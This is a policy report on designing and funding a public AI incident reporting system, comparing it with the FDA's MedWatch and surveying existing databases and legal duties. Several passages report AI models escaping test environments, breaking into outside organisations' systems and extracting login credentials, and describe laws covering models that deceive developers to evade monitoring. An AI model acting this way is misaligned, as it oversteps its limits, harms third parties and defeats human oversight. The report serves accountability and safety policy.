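# Designing and Funding a Public Reporting System for AI Safety Incidents: A "MedWatch for AI"

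## What MedWatch does and what an AI version would have to do

An incident reporting system continuously collects reports of failures and near misses involving a technology already in use, so that someone can spot hazards and act on them. Medicine, aviation, road transport and computer security all have such systems. AI developers have a few recent legal duties to report incidents, and there are some public collections of AI incidents built mostly from news stories. A government or funder that wants a more complete system has to decide what to collect, who will run it and how to pay for it.

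An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents in almost the same way, as events that harmed or could have harmed individuals, property or the environment. General-purpose AI means models that people can use for almost any task, such as those behind the popular chatbots.

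The most familiar model for such a service is MedWatch, the programme through which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of harm from medicines and medical devices. No programme called "MedWatch for AI" exists, and the name is only a comparison. The comparison is useful because the medical reporting system is old enough to have a record of failures as well as successes, but it misleads in places because a chatbot is much harder to report on than a pill.

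### How MedWatch works

Drug makers test medicines before sale but still miss some side effects, mostly because trials include too few patients. According to Kessler's *Introducing MEDWatch* (1993), an application for a new drug typically includes safety data on several hundred to several thousand patients. A trial of 3,000 people has a better than even chance of missing a reaction that affects one user in 5,000. The reaction appears later, when far more people take the drug, often together with other drugs, and someone then has to report it to the regulator. AI developers face a similar problem. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that tests before release cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in real use, and that released models continue to surprise their developers.

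MedWatch began on 3 June 1993, according to LSU Law's *The MedWatch Program*. The FDA already accepted reports of adverse events (harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product is shown to have caused it), but few arrived. One study estimated that about 1% of serious events were reported to the agency. Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, said that doctors tended to attribute bad reactions to the disease, that reporting was not part of American medical culture, and that doctors who did want to report faced separate forms for drug reactions, drug quality problems, device faults and reactions to devices. MedWatch combined these into a one-page form with a single postal address.

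The MedWatch form has two versions. Form 3500 is for voluntary reports, which anyone can file, including patients. Its instructions tell clinicians to report without waiting for proof, but only when the outcome is serious: death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, disability, a birth defect, or treatment to prevent permanent damage. Form 3500A is for mandatory reports by parties named in law, including drug manufacturers. For devices, the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the mandatory reporters as manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes. They must report when they learn of information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This is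 in effect a legal duty to report near misses, and it has operated for years in a litigious industry.

Until 2026 the reports went into seven databases, including FAERS for drugs, VAERS for vaccines and MAUDE for devices. Together they took in about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA. On 11 March 2026 the agency launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and promised to include every product by the end of May. The drug database moved immediately. Vaccine reports now appear in AEMS, but VAERS keeps its own website and reporting rules, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. The device database missed the deadline. In late July the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still gave the date of its move only as "in 2026", and The Capitol Forum's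 *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) shows that the old database was still in monthly use in August. People still submit reports through MedWatch, and AEMS is becoming the database that stores them.

MedWatch differs from a complaints box because the regulator can act on the reports. FDA staff screen the database for signals, patterns that suggest a new or growing hazard and warrant investigation. Every quarter the agency publishes the drug signals it is evaluating, with a warning that a listing does not mean the drug caused the harm. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency may then clear the drug, gather more data, require a new label or a formal plan to manage the risk, or, at most, suspend or withdraw the drug from sale.

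### One report about a menopause drug

Health Imaging's *FDA webinar* describes what happens to a report inside the agency. A safety evaluator reads the report and looks for similar ones. The review may lead the FDA to consult the manufacturer, and it sometimes leads to more studies of patients.

Veozah, a pill for the hot flashes of menopause, shows that a single report can lead to a stronger warning. When the FDA approved it in May 2023, the label already warned of raised liver values and required blood tests. The drug database then received a report about a patient whose liver tests had been normal before she started the pill. Within 40 days she had jaundice, itching and dark urine, and one liver enzyme had risen to more than ten times its normal level. Her prescriber looked for other causes with an ultrasound and tests for viral hepatitis, and found none. After she stopped the drug, her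 symptoms faded and her blood values slowly returned to normal. The FDA (2024) concluded that Veozah had injured her liver. In September 2024 it added a warning of liver injury to the label and called for more frequent blood tests, and in December it added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

The FDA has not said whether the prescriber, the patient or the manufacturer filed that report. The origin is clear in an older case described by Kessler, in which a hospital linked dangerously high potassium in two intensive-care patients to two tube-feeding products. The university's laboratory tested the products and found about twice the potassium stated on the label. The FDA followed up, found 150% to 250% of the declared amount across all the manufacturer's product lines, and began a recall.

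In both cases, a tiny number of patients was enough because the reports named the product and included measurements and a check for other explanations. Veozah was also already suspected of harming the liver. Even so, one report can establish that a harm happens without establishing how often, and the FDA said it could not tell how likely the injury was.

Most reports are nothing like this, and a legal duty does not by itself make them better. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* of "summary reports", in which a device maker bundles many events into one filing. In 2019 the FDA announced the end of an earlier summary programme, but it kept allowing the practice through exemptions that it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the maker identified no problem with the device or its use. In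 11%, the maker wrongly recorded a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others. A designer who copies MedWatch's rules without including a way to check the filings should expect similar problems with reports from AI companies.

### The six things a designer has to specify

Gailmard, Spence and two other Stanford researchers divide any such system into six elements in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper on adverse event reporting for AI. The elements are reportable events, the information and process for reporting, the reporters, the timeline, the sharing of information, and penalties and protections. Leaving one undefined tends to undermine the others. For instance, a strict deadline has little effect if no one can tell which events trigger it.

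| Element | In MedWatch | For a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Serious outcomes from a short list, plus dangerous device malfunctions | Harm may also fall on savings, reputations or computer networks, where "serious" has no settled meaning |
| Information and process | One form in two versions, with fields for patient, product and event | The person harmed may not know which model was involved |
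| Reporters | Manufacturers, importers and care facilities must; clinicians and patients may | The developer, the firm that builds on the model and the user each see only part of the event |
| Timeline | 30 days for device makers; no deadline for volunteers | Software can spread a fault in hours; EU data protection law allows 72 hours for reporting a data breach |
| Sharing | Public reports without patients' or reporters' names | A full account may expose a private conversation or a method of misuse that others could copy |
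| Penalties and protections | The FDA withholds reporters' names from the public; Gailmard and colleagues also list a shield from civil liability for clinicians | A firm that reports honestly may be writing the evidence for a lawsuit against itself |

Gailmard and colleagues favour a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting close to the FDA's. Developers would have to report only the most severe events, and reporting would be voluntary for the rest. They fear that a broader duty would overwhelm the agency with poor reports.

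### Where the comparison with medicines holds

MedWatch depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook because they are ordinary in medicine: someone can identify the product involved, the person who sees the harm is often trained to recognise it, and the agency that receives the report can make the manufacturer act.

An AI version of MedWatch would be weakest at identifying the product. A device report has fields for brand, model, catalogue number and lot number, and a device from a given lot stays the same. Doctors can still misidentify the cause of an injury. Kessler recalls patients who had life-threatening allergic reactions during barium enemas. Their doctors blamed the barium and reported a drug reaction, but the cause was the latex on the tip of the tube. An AI product has many components that could be overlooked in the same way. Somebody who gets dangerous advice from a shopping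 or health app may know only the app's name. The app also depends on a particular version of a model, hidden instructions from the company that runs the app, and perhaps extra training by that company, which Gailmard and colleagues note can weaken the model's safety features. Any of these can change overnight without the user noticing, so the product described in a report may no longer exist by the time anyone reads it.

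A user's form will rarely identify the product well enough, so identification depends on the developer or the app's operator keeping records and handing over the relevant part. With those records, an AI report could provide better evidence than a medical one, because a log can preserve the exact exchange that led to the harm, while a doctor has to reconstruct events from memory and blood samples. An old report also remains somewhat useful after an update, since the new version may have the same fault.

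Some settings already have trained reporters. Hospital clinicians file incident reports, and in 2026 ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, widened its reporting network to include errors and near misses involving AI tools in patient care. Elsewhere, the witness is usually an ordinary user with no professional duty to report and no habit of it. American doctors had the training, yet by that early estimate they and everyone else reported only about one serious event in a hundred, so there is little reason to expect a high reporting rate from a voluntary form for the general public.

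It is also harder to judge what caused the harm. The doctor who prescribed Veozah could rule out hepatitis, stop the pill and watch the patient recover. With a chatbot, repeating the question may produce a different answer, and much of the harm occurs only after a person decides to act on what the chatbot wrote. For general-purpose models, then, a larger share of the expert work has to happen after the report arrives, and a budget that covers only a web form and a database will be too small.

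The powers available to act on a report depend on where the harm occurs. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices deceptive business practices) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already hold recall or enforcement powers that reach AI products in their fields. They would therefore send reports about AI in medical devices through the FDA's existing channels, and reports about AI in aviation through the existing aviation channels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, similarly argues that existing powers may be able to deal with many of the risks that reports uncover, and that the reports would show where lawmakers need to add new powers.

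This works well for a faulty driver-assistance system, which has one obvious regulator, but badly for a single model that gives the same bad answer to a patient, an investor and a schoolchild. Three agencies might each receive one report and see no pattern, and none of them oversees the model itself. The federal body closest to that role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its budget for fiscal year 2024 was $10 million, a little over a quarter of what the FDA was spending each year just to run its databases. The condition mostly does not hold for general-purpose models at present. A reporting system could still warn the public and alert the agencies that do have powers, but it could not order a fix.

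### The public collections that already exist

Three public collections of AI incidents are already running. The AI Incident Database is a non-governmental project long associated with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group the articles about it under one entry. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and finds its entries by automatically scanning news worldwide. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is an independent effort that covers public disputes about AI as well as harms. All three rely largely on press reports and public submissions.

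Researchers and journalists use these collections, which are the obvious place to start looking for examples of what can go wrong. But they omit harms that no journalist covered and no volunteer submitted, as well as nearly every near miss that a company noticed and quietly fixed. Nobody has to report to them, and the AI Incident Database offers no formal legal protection to people who do, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Its editors also can't make a developer disclose which version of a model was running. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found no concerted federal effort in the United States to gather incidents and learn from them, which left the work to volunteers, nonprofits and the press.

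## Test whether private actors will supply the system themselves

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two AI incident databases that rely on voluntary reports and found that neither gave anyone an incentive to report. This alone does not prove that a government has to step in, because AI developers, hospitals and insurers have their own reasons to learn from failures. If they will build an adequate system themselves, public money is better spent elsewhere.

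Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that private actors will supply the system. Incident reports are close to a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a voluntary federal reporting hub, calls the whole collection of reports a public good. Because private suppliers can't charge most of the people who benefit from a public good, they tend to produce less of it than its total benefits would justify, which economists call a market failure.

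### Why a firm would keep quiet

Suppose a developer finds that its model reveals other people's data when a user phrases a request in a certain way. If the developer publishes the finding, other developers can check their own models and customers can take precautions. The developer gains little, because it already knows about the fault and can fix it quietly, yet it bears the whole burden of reporting.

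The greatest drawback of reporting may be legal, because a candid report can become evidence of negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, finds signs of this problem in cyber insurance. Insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they withhold the results of forensic investigations. A report may also bring bad press or show competitors how a product works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Competitors can also learn from a company's reports without filing any themselves.

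People harmed by AI often cannot tell that an AI was involved, so they may not complain or sue as people harmed in most industries eventually would. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its AI model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Neither of the two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Even a victim who notices may not know whose AI was responsible. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes failed attempts in May and June to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. Transluce, a research lab, reported them to the Canadian government in late September. It could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, although the tactics resembled those of agents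 it had traced to the company.

The incentive to stay silent varies by incident. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work better for "common interest risks", where the reporters themselves want the event known. A hospital reporting a fault in a supplier's software and a developer warning others about a hacker attacking all of them both have this interest. For other risks, Bommasani and colleagues think reporting needs legal protection or some other incentive.

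### A worked example

Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm $200,000 and brings it $50,000, perhaps through goodwill from customers. Twenty other firms gain $30,000 each because they can fix the same fault before it hurts them. The total benefit is $650,000, which exceeds the cost by $450,000. But the reporting firm would lose $150,000, so it stays silent. It will report only if someone makes up at least that difference by paying it, protecting it from some of the cost, or penalizing silence.

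The simplest remedy is to pay for the report. The other twenty firms could fund this themselves. If each contributed $7,500, they would cover the shortfall, and each would still be $22,500 better off. But each would prefer to let the other nineteen pay, and none of them knows there is a report to buy.

How well protection works depends on what makes up the $200,000. Say that $100,000 is expected legal cost, $60,000 is damage from bad press, $20,000 is the advantage given to competitors and $20,000 is staff time. A complete safe harbour (a legal promise not to use an honest report to punish whoever made it) would remove the legal cost. The firm would still face $100,000 in costs for a $50,000 benefit, so it would stay silent. If the body receiving the report also withheld the firm's name from the public, the cost would fall to $40,000 and the firm would report. But a safe harbour that blocks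 civil claims may deprive injured people of compensation, which is part of the expected legal cost.

Whether a fine makes the firm report depends on the chance of getting caught. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover it didn't report, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million to change its decision. At 50%, a fine a little over $300,000 is enough. A reporting duty without inspections may therefore have little effect.

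On the same figures, a club of firms that share reports with one another could make all its members much better off. If all 21 firms have one such incident each and all report, every firm spends $200,000 and gains $650,000, for a net gain of $450,000. But a member that hides its own incident and reads everyone else's reports gains $600,000 and spends nothing. The club can expel members that never contribute, but it can't easily detect an incident that a member has hidden.

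Most proposals combine several remedies. Croxton and colleagues would give contributors earlier or fuller access to the pooled reports, which makes a public good partly exclusive to reward those who supply it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that regulators give "good faith" credit to firms that disclose near misses. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of Indian telecoms regulation, proposes compliance benefits for firms that manage risks actively. These remedies can help only when someone knows about the incident and is deciding whether to report it.

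| Cause of silence | Remedy that addresses it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the benefit goes to others | Payment, a legal duty, or privileged access to the pooled reports | Payment may attract trivial reports |
| Lawsuits and penalties | Legal protection for honest reports | May leave victims without compensation |
| Bad press | Publication without the firm's name | Customers cannot avoid the faulty product |
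| Competitors learn from the report | Removal of technical secrets, or a duty on every developer | Less detail makes the report less useful |
| Victims do not know that an AI was involved | Duties to keep logs and to notify the people affected | Only works if the developer finds the incident |
| The developer has not looked | Required monitoring, with outside checks | Expensive, and needs access to private records |

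### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested this argument. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and the next day it identified the three break-ins it had overlooked. In the most serious, Claude had extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The benefits of OpenAI's disclosure thus went to a competitor and to organisations that the competitor's model had attacked.

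*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to that report, but its own accompanying update consisted of seven bullet points and a promise to publish more after an internal review. Hugging Face, as the victim, had less to fear from candour than OpenAI, whose models had done the damage, although OpenAI may also have needed more time.

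Contrary to the theory's prediction of silence, both companies disclosed without any apparent legal duty to publish. Anthropic could probably have avoided mentioning the two organisations that had noticed nothing. Reputation is a plausible explanation, since a developer that markets itself as careful can gain from looking candid. An admission also does less damage to a company's reputation when a competitor has already made one and drawn the first headlines.

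The disclosures were less impressive for their completeness and accuracy. In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The company also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but readers in July had very little they could use to check its first account.

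Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October with milder cases, some of them on US government websites. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that officials can learn things from a voluntary disclosure that other developers and researchers cannot.

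Nobody outside the companies knows how much they have left out. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm. An unknown share would still count as near misses.

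Before that summer, the laboratories mostly published reports about misuse by other people. In November 2025, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly reported on malicious users, but it found no framework for reporting serious incidents at either company, or at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This is roughly what Bommasani and colleagues' distinction would predict, since a developer looks better when it catches a criminal than when it reports its own model's mistakes.

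### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing to the club in the worked example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up channels for sharing safety information. The members announced a signed agreement in March 2025, after working out its scope with their experts and lawyers for about a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

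Under the agreement, members share information about flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which get around a model's safeguards. They also share information about threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their defences and tests.

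Sharing is still limited to the six members, though the Forum plans a pilot with other AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. The Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and strengthened their safeguards as a result, but its one-year review, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, gives no counts or public data. Flaws in a member's own model are within scope, but without counts outsiders can't tell whether members share the embarrassing ones. Most everyday harms are out of scope. For example, a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice or an AI agent spending a customer's savings doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

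The Forum keeps the scope narrow because it thinks specialists will keep contributing only if they get information they can use. It also accepts much of the incentive argument, and thinks sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

### ECRI's network for patient care

ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, shows that a private body can collect reports for decades. Its Problem Reporting Network has accepted reports about medical devices and technology since 1972, free of charge and in confidence. In August 2026, ECRI opened a route for healthcare organisations and clinicians to report AI errors. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and share their findings with the person who submitted it. If they identify a hazard, ECRI informs manufacturers, care providers and regulators.

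The incentives here are much better than in the worked example. A clinician who reports a faulty tool gets a free expert investigation, and much of the embarrassment falls on the manufacturer. ECRI also uses the reports in its published rankings of health technology hazards.

The network still leaves large gaps. It covers only patient care, ECRI's appeal for reports isn't aimed at patients, and the public sees ECRI's warnings and rankings but not the reports. As a nonprofit, ECRI can't order a manufacturer to hand over logs. It is too early to know how many AI reports the network will receive. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, and 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure. The survey is too small to give a good estimate of how common errors are, but if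 a third of specialists can't tell whether they have seen one, many errors will go unreported however easy the form is. After running the network for more than half a century, ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its top ten patient safety concerns for 2026.

### Insurers

Insurers want data on AI losses because they can't price policies well without knowing how often things go wrong. In principle, they could require reports as a condition of cover and charge careless firms more. But an insurer mostly sees its own customers' claims, and near misses rarely produce claims. An insurer that has collected good loss data also has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors.

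*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is favourable to insurance as a way of managing AI risk but does not rely on insurers alone to solve the reporting problem. It recommends a government-run incident database that would collect simple, anonymised, voluntary reports and give the industry trend analyses and advice on good practice in return. It also calls for transparency requirements and clearer liability rules, because firms will otherwise keep hiding their findings.

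### The case against a public scheme

A sceptic can accept that reports are a public good and still oppose a government programme. Liability already gives developers a reason to prevent harm, insurers can price some of the remaining risk, and companies that hide failures risk their reputations. Regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft also have powers over AI products in their own fields. These pressures might produce enough reporting, and private efforts are still growing. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

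Public schemes can also be delayed, lack features that companies value, or lose their funding, as recent US efforts to share security information show. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date for an AI information-sharing centre that the White House had ordered the year before, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security set up a new council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure, but its charter omitted the liability protection that companies had valued most in the old council, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes. CIS's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a cyber information-sharing centre that kept operating after it lost its federal funding.

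A public scheme could also crowd out private ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if telling other companies about a problem triggers a duty to tell a regulator, so the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring developers to report near misses. It points out that although several jurisdictions already have mandatory reporting, the public learned of recent incidents only from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

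The Forum's warning makes sense, but its members have an interest in avoiding regulation, and the Forum gives no measured example of crowding out in AI. Medicine offers some evidence against the warning, since ECRI's network was about two decades old when MedWatch began and both still operate. ECRI urges hospitals to report through the required government channels as well. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that US government funding of biomedical research did not displace private investment. That comparison is weaker, because mandatory reports, unlike research grants, create legal risk for companies.

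The more basic weakness in the argument from liability is that a lawsuit requires a victim who knows about the harm and can identify the defendant. In the cases Anthropic found, the victims it reached did not know about the harm until the company told them. Liability can also discourage investigations that would reveal a fault. It probably works best for visible injuries with one obvious manufacturer, where a new reporting system is least needed.

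The case for relying on private actors would be stronger if the Forum published counts of the flaws that members reported in their own models, or if laboratories kept disclosing incidents unknown to outsiders after public attention had moved on. It would be much weaker if outside investigators regularly found serious incidents that a company had known about and kept quiet. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff, and similar arrangements could provide such evidence. The case for a public scheme would also be stronger if a fault injured one company's users after another company had quietly fixed it. Sceptics of a public scheme could point to any new reporting duty that was followed by a fall in voluntary sharing.

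### Is the market failing, or just young?

Some shortages disappear as an industry matures. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) identifies three obstacles to British companies that make tools for testing and securing AI: unclear future regulation, uncertainty about which products will be useful, and weak current demand. All three can fade with time, and a government can speed this up with clear rules and some early funding, including grants. Any shortage of software for analysing incidents may well be temporary too, because its makers can charge for it. The reports are harder to sell. A funder should therefore ask the following questions about each part of the system separately.

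1. Would the supplier still lose money if the rules were clear and demand were strong? If so, waiting will not help.
2. Can the supplier charge the people who benefit without making the product much less useful? This is feasible for software, but a safety warning loses most of its value if only subscribers see it.
3. Do the people harmed know enough to complain, sue or switch to another product? If they don't, liability and reputation will both be weak.
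4. Are the gaps closing? Check whether the Forum has admitted new companies, widened its scope or published figures since its first year. Set a date for the next check, so that "the market is young" does not become a permanent excuse.
5. Would removing one obstacle be enough? If companies would report under a limited legal shield, a government may not need to pay for reports or compel them.
6. Have older industries solved the same problem privately? Medicine has had ECRI since 1972, and the United States still requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries.

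## List the reporting duties and channels that already exist

The European Union and California already require some AI developers to report incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which an AI agent leaves the environment its operator set for it and acts on outside systems. The White House has still demanded such reports since October 2026, but it has not named a penalty for refusing.

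The table covers general AI rules as of early December 2026. Older rules for particular products also apply. For example, the maker of an AI-based medical device must file the FDA's mandatory form, and in 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Penalty | What the public sees |
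|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73. Adopted in 2024, but tied to delayed rules on high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident": grave harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure; national authority | Set by each member state | Nothing by default |
| EU AI Act, Article 55. In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same definition, which non-binding guidance extends to cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code; EU AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing by default |
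| California, SB 53. In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a public safety authority if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended. Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's | 72 hours; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A yearly report from the office |
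| AI Incident Reporting Act. Introduced in the House on 25 June 2026; not law | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days; Commerce | None before enactment | Congressional leaders would hear of the worst cases |
| Defense Department programme. Proposed in May 2026 for the 2027 defence authorisation act | Service members, civilian staff and contractors | Actual or foreseeable harm, operation outside approved guardrails, or a material loss of performance | No deadline announced; an official chosen by the defence secretary | None before enactment | Nothing promised |
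| White House demand, 9 October 2026. No statute behind it | All AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately; federal officials | None named | Nothing promised |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026. Voluntary | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | "Control incidents" and near misses | Voluntary; the three agencies | None | Whatever the developer chooses to share |

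### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties that share one definition of a "serious incident." The definition covers any malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It excludes events that could have led to one of these outcomes but did not.

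Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider has to report once it sees a likely causal link between its system and the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. This duty was originally due to begin in August 2026 with the other high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists enforcement against general-purpose models, transparency rules, and enforcement of the bans on certain practices as having begun on 2 August 2026, but does not list the high-risk rules. Anyone planning around Article 73 should check the amended text for the product in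 question and expect few reports until the high-risk rules apply.

Article 55 matters more for the big laboratories. It obliges developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for the code.

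The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The office did so after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

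OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. The dispute is a warning to anyone designing a reporting system, because specialists cannot agree on whether the most developed reporting law covered the year's most widely discussed AI incident. A company's own lawyers would have to settle the question within five days, and they have an obvious reason to read the definition narrowly.

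### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event;
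- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's threshold, including those in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

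Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. This is the closest thing in American AI law to MedWatch's voluntary form. However, it uses the same narrow definition, and a member of the public would rarely be able to tell that a model had deceived its developer. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

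New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it close to California's law. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, so a developer that operates nationally will work to that limit from January. The shorter deadline will bring reports in sooner but won't increase their number, because all three states define incidents in essentially the same way.

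### Two proposals in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers would have seven days after discovering an incident to report it, and Commerce would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. Leaving the thresholds to the department would let it adjust them as models change, which is not easy under a statute like California's, but it would also give the industry a second chance to narrow the duty after Congress has voted. The bill had not become law by December.

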